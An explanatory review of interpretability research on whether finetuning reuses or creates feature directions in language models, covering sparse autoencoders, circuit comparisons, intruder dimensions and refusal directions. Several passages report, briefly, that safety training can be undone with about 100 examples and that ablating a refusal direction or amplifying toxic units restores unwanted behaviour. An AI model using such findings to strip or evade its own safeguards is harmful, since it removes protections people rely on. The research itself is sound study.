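# Does finetuning reuse a model's existing directions or create new ones? The evidence from features

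## What would count as reusing a direction or creating one

Finetuning is the further training of a neural network after a long first round of training, and most language models that people talk to have gone through it. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, then finetunes it on a much smaller set of examples until it answers questions, turns down some requests or works through a mathematics problem step by step. Finetuning takes far less computation than the first stage but still changes behaviour a great deal, so researchers have asked whether it mostly puts existing internal structure to new uses or also builds new structure. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, wrote that researchers had favoured reuse as a hypothesis in earlier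 studies, but that conclusive evidence was still missing.

The question is difficult partly because "reuse" and "new" can each mean several things. Here, the starting model is the model just before the finetuning under study, which may be a base model or an already tuned chat model. The finetuned model is the same model afterwards.

### Activations, directions and features

Modern language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At every token position the model holds a list of numbers, its activations, and each layer adds its output to the list. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

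h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention output is added. The attention block Attn moves information between token positions, and the MLP block transforms each position separately.

A list of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. Much research on how language models work internally assumes that a concept often corresponds to a direction, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the activations lie along it. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A feature is a concept or property that the model itself represents, and most work on finetuning assumes that each feature has its own direction.

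One simple way to find a direction for refusal is to average the activations over prompts that the model refuses, do the same for prompts that it answers, and subtract the second average from the first. Two interventions then test whether the resulting vector v affects refusal. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation h while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, and the experimenter checks whether refusal appears. Ablation removes the component of h along v, replacing h with h − (h·v)v when v has length 1, and the experimenter checks whether refusal goes away.

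There are probably many more features than dimensions. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but an enormous number can be nearly so, and the superposition hypothesis holds that models exploit this, at the price of slight interference between features. It would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the packing. An SAE rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum,

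h(x) ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

in which the vectors d₁, d₂ and so on form a large dictionary and nearly all the weights are zero for any given text x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises, or simply caps, the number of weights in use. Each dictionary entry is a latent. It has a direction, the decoder vector d_j, and an activation pattern f_j, which records the texts that trigger it and how strongly. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and it can be wrong.

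Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

### Kinds of finetuning

In supervised finetuning, the developer supplies prompts with the desired answers, and training makes each token of those answers more likely. Developers typically turn a base model into a chat model this way. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

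Low-rank adapters (LoRA) limit which weights may change, and they can be used with either training signal. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. At rank 1, the correction adds b(a·x) to the layer's output, which is the same vector b for every input, scaled by how far the input x lies along a. Even a change this small need not reuse existing directions, because a and b could each match an old direction or none.

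Such comparisons only make sense if the two models share a coordinate system. A finetuned model inherits its coordinate system from the starting model, whereas two models trained separately from scratch generally don't share one. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives a measure of how well the coordinates are preserved in four versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, each finetuned on a single task. The cosine similarity between activations before and after finetuning stayed above 0.96 at every layer and on every task. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22.

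### Five outcomes in place of two

A latent has a direction and a set of triggers, and the later layers turn its activity into effects on the output. Two latents can match in one of these three respects and differ in the others. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proved that directions and triggers place no constraint on each other, even when the SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents can have identical directions and never fire on the same text, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together.

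Suvorikova and colleagues also worked out how a latent's effect depends on its triggers and direction. If the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map J, the similarity of two latents' effects is the similarity of their triggers multiplied by the cosine between Jd₁ and Jd₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the latents' directions. Perpendicular directions can therefore have the same effect if J maps both to the same vector. Suvorikova and colleagues compare dictionaries for one unchanging model, so J is the same for both. Finetuning can also change J, so a direction may have a different effect afterward even if its triggers stay the same.

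Within a single model, the three usually vary together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared a smaller and a larger SAE for GPT-2 and found that, above a cosine of 0.5, similarity of direction accounted for 87 percent of the variation in similarity of triggers. But finetuning is the kind of operation that might change one without the others, so it is safer to check each separately, which gives five possible outcomes.

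1. The direction stays and its strength changes. To see this, project both models' activations onto the direction for many texts and plot one set of values against the other. The points should fall along a straight line through the origin with a slope other than 1. Minder and colleagues saw a general effect of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, another small Google model: activations were larger in the chat version than in the base version, so that finetuning had amplified representations common to both.

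2. The direction stays and its triggers change. On the same plot some points now leave the line, because certain texts activate the direction in the finetuned model and not in the starting model. Steering the starting model along the direction should already produce the behaviour, since all that finetuning supplied was the occasion for it. Minder and colleagues describe a concept with one direction in both models that is active on overlapping but different sets of texts. Anyone who looked only at the texts where the chat model alone was active would take the concept for new.

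3. The direction and its triggers stay and its downstream effects change. The projections agree, and yet adding the same vector to both models gives different behaviour. The "backtracking" direction in a Llama base model is an example: adding it makes the reasoning-tuned version abandon a line of thought and start again, while the base model does nothing of the kind.

4. The direction itself moves. It may rotate, in which case the old triggers still work but the activity lies along a somewhat different vector; the evidence would be close agreement in triggers together with a lowered cosine. Or the finetuned model may blend a few old directions into one that the starting model did not use as a unit. Then a handful of old directions, suitably weighted, should add up to nearly the whole of the new vector.

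5. A direction appears that carries information the starting model did not represent. Suppose a company sorts its products into two groups by a private rule and finetunes a model on the list. A probe (a simple classifier fitted to activations) that learns the groups from half of the products should do no better than chance on the other half in the starting model, and should succeed in the finetuned one. Even this is not quite enough. If the groups turn out to be "withdrawn" and "on sale", the finetuned model might mark them along a direction that the starting model already had for discontinued goods, and the case would belong under outcome 2. A convincing case needs a direction that no old one accounts for, information that simple probes cannot find in the starting model, and an ablation showing that the finetuned behaviour depends on it.

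Finetuning can produce several of these outcomes at once, and a single behaviour may depend on two or three of them. Outcomes 1 to 3 are clearly reuse, and outcome 5 is creation. Outcome 4 is in between, and how much of it counts as reuse depends on what one accepts as a mix.

### Why only a mix of a few directions counts

Every vector in a d-dimensional space is a weighted sum of any d vectors that span the space. SAE dictionaries usually have many more latents than the space has dimensions. If the latents' directions span the space, every direction is a combination of them, including a random direction or one for a concept that was absent from the starting model's training data. Showing that a new direction is a combination of existing ones therefore doesn't help determine whether finetuning reused a direction or created one.

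The claim that a new direction is a mix of old ones is informative only if it limits how many old directions the mix may use. Rebuilding a new direction almost exactly from three latents out of tens of thousands would be a striking result, because it could easily have failed, but we would learn nothing if it took two thousand.

How many existing latents a direction can combine and still count as reused is partly a matter of convention. The dictionaries of Minder and colleagues offer a natural point of comparison. They use about 100 latents at a time to describe a whole activation vector, which includes everything the model represents at that token, so a single direction that needs as many is not a simple mix of latents. A better guide is to calculate how well the same number of latents can reconstruct a random vector.

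### What a cosine can mean

In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about 0.02 in size. If the axes are chosen so that the fixed direction lies along the first, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's 2,304 coordinates sum to 1, so each averages 1/2,304, and the typical size of a coordinate is the square root of that, 1/48. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the same rule, one over the square root of the number of dimensions, and gets 0.036 for 768 dimensions.

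Researchers, though, seldom compare a new direction with a single old one. They search a dictionary for the best match, and the best of many chance matches is larger than a typical one. Each chance cosine behaves roughly like a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d. The probability that a draw exceeds t standard deviations shrinks about as fast as exp(−t²/2), so among N draws the largest sits near the t for which N·exp(−t²/2) equals 1. That gives t = √(2 ln N), and a best cosine of about

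√(2 ln N / d)

With 73,728 latents, 32 for each dimension, ln N is 11.2 and the formula gives 0.099, slightly above the usual value of about 0.09. Because N enters only through its logarithm, a dictionary ten times larger would raise the result only to about 0.11. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) uses the same dependence on log(n)/d to calculate how many random vectors fit into a space before any two noticeably overlap.

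The square of a cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. For three values in 2,304 dimensions:

| Cosine | Angle | Share of squared length in common | Length of the remainder | Standard deviations from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 1% | 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | 0.71 | 34 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% | 0.31 | 46 |

A cosine of 0.1 can be noise or a real but weak relation, depending on how the experimenter found it. If the experimenter chose one old direction in advance and then measured 0.1, that is nearly five standard deviations from chance, and the two vectors are probably related, although 99 percent of the new vector's squared length is orthogonal to the old direction. If 0.1 is the best match from a search through 73,728 latents, a random vector would do about as well.

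A cosine of 0.7 is too high to be chance, but several different situations can produce it. A vector halfway between two perpendicular old directions has a cosine of 0.707 with each, which is the simplest case of outcome 4, a mix of two. A vector made of one old direction and an equally long component that matches nothing in the starting model also has a cosine of 0.707 with the old direction, and half of it may be new. Two noisy estimates of the same feature can also have a cosine of about 0.7. To tell these cases apart, one has to search the dictionary again for whatever the first match left unexplained.

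A cosine of 0.95 is good evidence that the direction survived, but it leaves outcomes 1, 2 and 3 open because it doesn't measure triggers or effects. The part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is still 31 percent of the vector's length, about fifteen times the size of a chance overlap. The same calculation applies to the cosines above 0.96 in the four Gemma 3 1B models, which compare whole activation vectors. At exactly 0.96, the perpendicular part is 28 percent of the length, which is large enough to include one or more changed features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports that finetuning consistently disturbed features unrelated to the task despite these high cosines.

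In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from the same model, changing only the random seed, and paired up the latents. Their examples show what such cosine values look like in practice. In one pair with a cosine of 0.97, both latents fired on adverbs of frequency such as "often". In a pair at 0.75, both fired on percent signs. A pair at 0.44 matched abbreviations in legal citations with punctuation marks, and a pair at 0.10 matched abbreviated country names in court citations with stray characters inside longer words. They chose the low-scoring pairs partly because one side had a poor explanation, so these are illustrations and not averages. They counted two latents as the same if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both the decoder vectors and the encoder vectors that detect the latent.

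The random baseline is a floor, since real dictionaries are not random. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that trained latents are slightly more likely than random vectors to have high cosines with one another. A best-match cosine of 0.15 is therefore weak evidence of reuse, even though it exceeds the formula's value.

The same reasoning gives the missing control for sparse mixes. If the latents were scattered at random, the ten that best matched a random vector in 2,304 dimensions would together account for about 7 percent of its squared length, and the best hundred would account for more than a third. So if ten old latents explained 80 percent of the new direction, that would be strong evidence for outcome 4, but a hundred explaining 40 percent would be close to what chance would produce.

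### Presence is easier to show than absence

Any vector can be written down in the starting model's activation space, so to show that a direction was already present, we need to show that the starting model's activations vary along it with the concept, on texts that were not used to find it. The probe should be simple, because a sufficiently flexible mapping can extract a wanted structure even from a randomly initialised network, a finding that Barez and colleagues cite. A standard safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. If a simple probe passes that test, or if steering along the direction already brings out the behaviour in the starting model, that is enough to show the direction was present, even if other methods fail to find it.

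A failed search is much weaker evidence, because the dictionary may have been too small. In the GPT-2 comparison, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. In the examples shown, their nearest neighbours had a cosine similarity of around 0.3. Both dictionaries came from the same model, so the "novel" latents represented things that were already in it. The random seed also matters. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, and found that two runs shared only 30 percent of their latents. On a much smaller model, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents did not appear in any of eight further runs, and many of these had sensible interpretations. The overlap also depends on the type of SAE, and earlier work with smaller dictionaries and an older design found that over 90 percent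 of latents were shared.

Someone might train one SAE on a starting model and another on its finetuned version, and find that 70 percent of the latents have no match. Going by the Llama figures, two SAEs would differ that much without any finetuning. The comparison therefore needs a control in which both SAEs are trained on the starting model, and only the mismatch in excess of that control is evidence of change.

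Crosscoders, which train one dictionary on both models at once, avoid the matching problem but can wrongly assign a shared concept to one model alone. Minder and colleagues note that even their improved version cannot distinguish a latent that chat-tuning created (outcome 5) from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted (outcome 2). Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can also mistake rotation for novelty, and they advise treating every apparently model-exclusive feature as a hypothesis. A feature may also have no single direction, in which case a search among directions could miss it however large the dictionary is.

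Reuse is therefore easier to support than creation. A single successful experiment can establish that a finetuned behaviour uses an existing direction, but the claim that a direction is new only becomes more likely as different kinds of search fail to find it in the original model. This difference alone will bias a count of published cases towards reuse.

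## Comparing circuits and weights before and after finetuning

The case for reuse began with evidence of how little finetuning has to change, before researchers had the feature dictionaries they now use to test it. Aghajanyan and colleagues argued in 2021 that the change finetuning makes to a model has few effective dimensions, because training a small number of parameters was enough to reach 90 percent of the performance of full finetuning, which can change every weight. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) recounts that this result prompted the hypothesis behind LoRA, that a low-rank correction to the weights is enough to learn a new task.

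Finetuning also proved easy to reverse. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which as few as 100 further examples undid a model's safety training. A hundred examples are too few to teach a model harmful behaviour from scratch, so the model had presumably kept that ability through safety training.

This evidence covers the resources finetuning needs and how models behave, but it doesn't establish what happens inside them. In 2023 and 2024, several groups examined models' internals and mostly found that models used the same parts before and after finetuning. These groups compared attention heads, neurons and weights, so their results are only indirect evidence about features.

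### Entity tracking in Llama-7B and its descendants

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to follow which things are where in a text. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Llama-7B, a base model from Meta, answered correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for picking one of the seven objects at random.

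The study compared Llama-7B with three finetuned versions, Vicuna, Goat and FLoat. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared. Goat was trained on synthetic arithmetic problems with LoRA, and FLoat on the same problems without it. Vicuna was hardly better than Llama-7B at the box task, but Goat and FLoat both reached 82 percent accuracy, although arithmetic has no obvious connection with the task.

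Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find which of Llama's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, do the task. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a scrambled one with different boxes and objects. Then they copied activations from the scrambled run into the normal run along a single path between two components, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Working backwards from the output, they identified 90 heads in four groups, then dropped those that added less than 1 percent to the circuit's performance, leaving 72.

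The circuit finds the object by its position in the list. Heads at the earlier mention of the box's label gather information about that clause, and heads at the later mention use it to compute the object's position. A few more heads pass the position to the last token, where a large group called the "value fetchers" uses it to find the object's token and copy the object into the prediction. When the experimenters replaced the position signal with one from another prompt, the model named whichever object was at the other prompt's position.

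They then tested the same 72-head circuit in the finetuned models. To measure its faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output, then divided the resulting accuracy by the full model's. They also searched for a circuit in Goat from scratch, found one with 175 heads, and tested it in all four models.

| Model | Finetuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama's circuit | Faithfulness of Llama's circuit | Accuracy, Goat's circuit |
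|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Goat | arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| FLoat | arithmetic (without LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Llama's circuit persists after finetuning. It recovers at least 88 percent of each finetuned model's performance, whereas random sets of the same number of heads get almost nothing right. But it doesn't account for all of the improvement. Goat and FLoat need additional heads to raise their performance from about 0.73 to 0.82, and the circuits found in them are more than twice as large as Llama's. Goat's circuit includes 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's.

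The additional heads joined the circuit during finetuning but were already in the model, since finetuning adds no heads. The last column of the table suggests that they were already useful before finetuning. With only the 175 heads in Goat's circuit active, Llama answers 77 percent of the questions correctly, more than it does with all its heads active. Prakash and colleagues speculate that some of Llama's remaining heads interfere with producing the right answer. If so, arithmetic training may have helped partly by making better use of some existing heads and reducing interference from others.

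They also ran Goat and Llama on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of a group of Llama's heads with those of the same heads in Goat. Replacing the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's performance to Goat's level. This shows that the two models encode objects compatibly, but these outputs already contain the answer, so Llama's improvement is not surprising. Replacing the outputs of the heads that pass on the position is a better test, because Llama's own value fetchers then have to find the object. That also raised Llama's performance substantially, which suggests that finetuning had improved a signal that Llama could already use.

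The method left every MLP layer in place, so it would not have detected a new computation there. The circuit is also incomplete, even in Llama. Removing the heads that pass on the position lowers the circuit's accuracy to 2 percent but the full model's only to 23 percent, so other heads can partly replace them.

### Tasks that the starting model does badly

Llama-7B already answered two thirds of the box questions, so it must have had some mechanism for finetuning to improve. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier studies had relied on tasks like this, which the models already did fairly well. They chose mathematical problems at which the starting models did poorly, such as addition, least common multiples and number sequences, and finetuned three older open models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters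 on them. At each checkpoint, they scored the connections between components, called edges, by their effect on the answer and kept the top 5 percent as the circuit.

The components in the circuit changed little, and the edges between them changed two to three times as fast as the components did. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the changes slowed as accuracy rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that finetuning reorganises the edges into a new circuit, whereas the earlier account was that it adds some heads to the old one.

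How much this counts against reuse depends on what changed along those edges. A new edge between two old components could carry an old direction to a part of the model that had not used it before, which would be reuse with new effects. The method may also explain part of the difference between components and edges. A component usually belongs to such a circuit if any one of its edges does, so components will look more stable than edges regardless of what finetuning does.

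The result weakens the claim that finetuning only strengthens mechanisms that already work. The circuits found in the starting models were faithful, meaning they reproduced most of the full model's performance, but those models usually got their sums wrong. The circuits therefore weren't a working method for doing sums, and finetuning had to do more than strengthen them.

### Wrappers around old capabilities

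Nobody has a full list of an ordinary language model's abilities before finetuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by building small transformers whose abilities they chose themselves. They compiled some from a program and trained others on strings from a formal grammar.

In the main experiment, a model learns in pretraining to count how often certain letters, mainly a, occur in a string. Finetuning then trains it to count b. The finetuning data can contain a shortcut, where b occurs exactly once more than a in some or all of the strings. The model can then get the right answer for those strings by counting a as before and adding one.

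Models that had barely practised counting b in pretraining took the shortcut, and answered well only on strings where the shortcut worked. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the old capability, the finetuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small transformation. In this example, f counts the a's and g adds one. This is closest to outcome 3, because the model still represents the old count and later parts of the network use it differently.

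Pruning supported this interpretation. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons from models finetuned at a low learning rate restored some of their ability to count a's and made them worse at the finetuned task. A linear probe could still read the count of a's from the activations of most finetuned models.

The revival test, called reverse finetuning, trains the finetuned model on its original task again and measures how quickly the old performance returns. The control is a model that learned to count b in pretraining and now has to learn to count a. If finetuning had erased the old capability, both models should need about the same amount of training. When pretraining had included plenty of b-counting, the old skill came back within 100 to 1,000 steps. When it had included very little, the case that produces wrappers, revival took about 3,000 steps. The control needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning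 rate, so revival was much faster in the first case and moderately faster in the second.

They repeated the test on small language models that write children's stories. They finetuned the models to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. After one version of this finetuning, 12 percent of the stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model whose pretraining data had no twists. Thirty steps of retraining brought the finetuned model to 56 percent and the control to 31 percent, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. All but one of the percentages they report are multiples of a sixteenth, so each was probably measured on about 16 stories, and the difference at 30 steps may be nine stories against five. The loss curves are firmer evidence. The finetuned models' loss dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

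Jain and colleagues conclude that finetuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities, but their experiments also show when it can. Most of the evidence for intact capabilities comes from a learning rate one hundredth of that used in pretraining. At one tenth of the pretraining rate, the probe for the old count became less accurate in models with little practice at counting b. In the compiled models, a higher learning rate without the shortcut changed which letters the attention heads attended to. The shortcut also guarantees that a wrapper will solve the training problems. The study is therefore good evidence that finetuning tends to produce a wrapper when one is sufficient, but weaker evidence about tasks for which no old capability is close to what is needed.

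### Toxicity after preference training

Developers also finetune models to suppress behaviour. Lee and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. They trained the model to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones.

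Their analysis relies on a way of writing the output of an MLP block as a sum:

MLP(x) = σ(x·k₁)v₁ + σ(x·k₂)v₂ + …

Each unit's key vector kᵢ determines, through the nonlinear function σ, which inputs x activate the unit, and its value vector vᵢ is what the unit then adds to the residual stream. In the terms used for latents, the keys set the triggers and the values are the directions. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments with 94 percent accuracy, then picked out the 128 value vectors most similar to it. The ones they examined raised the probability of swear words, insults or sexual terms. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activations cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

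DPO reduced the score to 0.208, yet every parameter vector, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic units fired less strongly because small changes across the earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which moved the activations away from the regions where the toxic keys respond. This is outcome 2, in which the directions stay but prompts that used to trigger them no longer do.

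To confirm this, they multiplied just seven toxic key vectors by ten, which makes those units respond more strongly. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. The toxic vectors therefore still work after DPO, but the edit didn't necessarily reverse what the model had learned from DPO, since the same edit would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic as well.

Subtracting the probe's direction from the starting model's activations lowered the toxicity score to 0.245, so GPT-2 already had a direction that could produce much of the reduction in toxicity. Showing that DPO used this direction would require comparing it with the shift DPO caused at the same layer.

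The change was also much more spread out than the wrappers, which a few neurons could account for. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model may explain this, because it discourages large changes in any one place and ordinary finetuning usually lacks it.

### Intruder dimensions

Comparing weight vectors one by one can miss a change that is concentrated in a particular direction of the whole matrix. Singular value decomposition is better suited to finding one. It writes a weight matrix as a sum,

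W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which the vectors u have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, as are the vectors v, and the numbers σ, the singular values, run from largest to smallest. (These σ are numbers, unlike the function in the MLP formula.) Applied to an input x, the matrix gives

Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each term measures how far the input lies along v, multiplies the result by σ, and writes it along u. The top singular vectors are the ones the matrix amplifies most.

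Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the top ten singular vectors of each finetuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the starting matrix. If a vector's highest cosine similarity to these fell below a threshold, they called it an intruder dimension. LoRA introduced intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B, finetuned on mathematics or code, and in RoBERTa, a smaller model for classifying text, while full finetuning almost never did. But LoRA with a rank of 2,048 introduced none. Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions, and training only the matrix B in the product BA produced far fewer.

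Intruders also accumulated when they finetuned one model on several tasks in turn. Consistent with this, *VeFA* (2025) found that on a standard set of language tasks, LoRA introduced more intruders in the three tasks where training started from an already finetuned checkpoint.

To find out what intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced only the singular value of the top intruder in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model finetuned on mathematics at rank 256, cutting that value to 30 percent of its size removed a third of the forgetting, measured as the increase in loss on pretraining text, and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 percent. They conclude that intruders cause forgetting and that their size matters little for the task. Their size mattered more at rank 16, where the same cut lowered accuracy on the mathematics task by 15 percent, so at that lower rank the intruders held part of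 what the model had learned.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain why LoRA and full finetuning differ. An update that is weak compared with the matrix's existing singular values only tilts the old singular vectors slightly. Once its strength in one direction passes a critical value, a new top singular vector appears. They calculate this value for each matrix from the starting weights and predict that an intruder appears when the update is scaled by

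s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

where θ̄ is the critical strength, σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the LoRA update and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If s* is below 1, the update as trained should already have produced an intruder. LoRA squeezes its whole update into a few directions and can exceed the threshold, while full finetuning spreads its update over many and stays far below it.

Across 18 adapters, the formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the observed threshold in 82 percent of layers. This was no better than giving every layer its adapter's median observed threshold, which scored 83 percent. But the median can't distinguish between an adapter's layers, while the formula separated layers with intruders from layers without them fairly well, with an average score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

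The formula also implies that the number of intruders is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. When models were finetuned on mathematics at rank 256, 91 percent of layers had intruders in a Mistral model and none did in an OLMo-2 model. Xie and Alanwar attribute this difference to the layers' thresholds, which depend on the weights the models had before finetuning, so it probably doesn't mean that Mistral acquired new concepts and OLMo-2 acquired none.

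### Why a new weight direction is not yet a new feature

An intruder is new relative to the singular vectors of one matrix, and singular vectors are not features. A matrix with 4,096 output dimensions has at most 4,096 left singular vectors (the vectors u), all perpendicular to one another. A model probably has many more features than that, so most feature directions will not be close to any singular vector, even if the model had them before finetuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues note that a vector can have a very low cosine with every old singular vector and still be a linear combination of them.

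Suppose a developer adds a rank-1 correction b(a·x) to a layer, where b is the direction the starting model already uses for refusal. If the correction is strong enough, b becomes an intruder dimension, even though the finetuned model is reusing its old refusal direction with a as a new trigger.

Conversely, a matrix can keep all its old output vectors u and still produce a new direction in the activations, if finetuning changes which inputs trigger them so that they fire in a new combination. Small changes in many layers can also add up, as they did in GPT-2 after DPO. The absence of intruders after full finetuning is therefore not evidence against new features.

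Singular values also don't reflect which inputs a model receives. A term outputs σ(v·x)u, so a very large σ has little effect if the inputs rarely lie along v. Many weight matrices don't write to the residual stream, either. *VeFA* counts intruders in query and value matrices, which are internal parts of the attention block. A query matrix's output only helps determine how much attention each token receives, so the matrix's left singular vectors lie in a different space from residual-stream features, and their cosines with those features aren't meaningful.

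This gap between weights and activations also affects interventions. In one attempt to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow finetuning on narrow bad data, removing a direction from the weight gradients had no effect.

To connect an intruder to a feature, one would start with a matrix that writes to the residual stream and treat the intruder's u as a candidate direction in the activations. That direction would have to meet the same requirements as any other candidate for outcome 5.

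## Moving a direction from one model to the other

A new direction in a weight matrix may represent an old feature, so we can't tell from the weights alone whether a finetuned model uses its old directions. A more direct test is to take a direction from one model's activations and try it in the other. This is possible because finetuning preserves enough of the coordinate system for the same vector to have a meaning in both models.

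As in the earlier refusal example, the experimenter subtracts one average activation from another, but now does so in both models on the same texts and gets a vector from each. Reading a vector in a model, by projecting the activations onto it, shows whether they vary with the concept, while steering shows whether the later layers turn it into behaviour. The two models can each supply the vector and each receive it, which makes four combinations:

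| Vector from | Added to | If the behaviour appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned model | Finetuned model | The vector has a causal role, and the method works | The other three tests are hard to interpret |
| Starting model | Finetuned model | The finetuned model responds to a direction found in the old activations | The behaviour depends on another direction, or the estimate is poor |
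| Finetuned model | Starting model | The old later layers already turn this direction into the behaviour | Finetuning changed the later layers, or the direction means nothing in the old model |
| Starting model | Starting model | The old model can produce the behaviour when steered | The old model lacks the behaviour, or the estimate is poor |

If all four additions work, finetuning changed at most the direction's strength or its triggers (outcomes 1 and 2). If both vectors work in the finetuned model and neither works in the starting model, the direction has gained new effects (outcome 3). If the only addition that works is the finetuned model's own vector in the finetuned model, the direction may be new, but a poor estimate from the starting model could give the same pattern.

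### Refusal in base models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in each of 13 open chat models that largely controls whether the model refuses. In an appendix, they examined whether this direction existed before chat finetuning. They took the direction from the chat versions of four models and projected both the chat and base versions' activations onto it, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The projections were similar in the two versions, so the base models' activations already varied along the chat models' refusal direction. The researchers did not add the direction to the base models' activations, so this experiment did not test whether it affects those models' behavior.

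It is also unclear whether the base models represented harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that chat models' activations at the end of an instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while their activations at the template tokens after it cluster by whether the model refuses. Steering along the harmfulness direction can also lead to refusal, but the two directions had opposite effects in a task designed to separate them. Because a chat model refuses nearly every harmful prompt, subtracting its activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful prompts gives a vector that mixes the two concepts. A base model's activations could score high on this vector because they represent harmfulness, even if the model has no tendency to refuse.

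Some base models do refuse, however. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted the replies that began with phrases such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90 percent. Both refused about 3 percent of harmless requests. The prompts labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, which probably encourages a base model to imitate a chatbot. Small changes to a prompt can also shift the rates considerably.

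Kissane and colleagues then used 32 pairs of instructions to compute a direction from each version, and added it to the base model. Adding either direction made the base models refuse more than 88 percent of harmful requests, but it also made them refuse harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the direction from the base model removed almost all of its refusals. These two base models therefore already used the direction to refuse, and Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat finetuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

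The results for LLaMA 1 7B were less clear. Steering still made it refuse, but the base model's direction often produced "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims not to understand the request or says it can't help. Ablation had little effect on the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, its chat version, ablation worked with the chat model's direction but not with the base model's, which suggests that chat finetuning gave Vicuna a different way of representing refusal.

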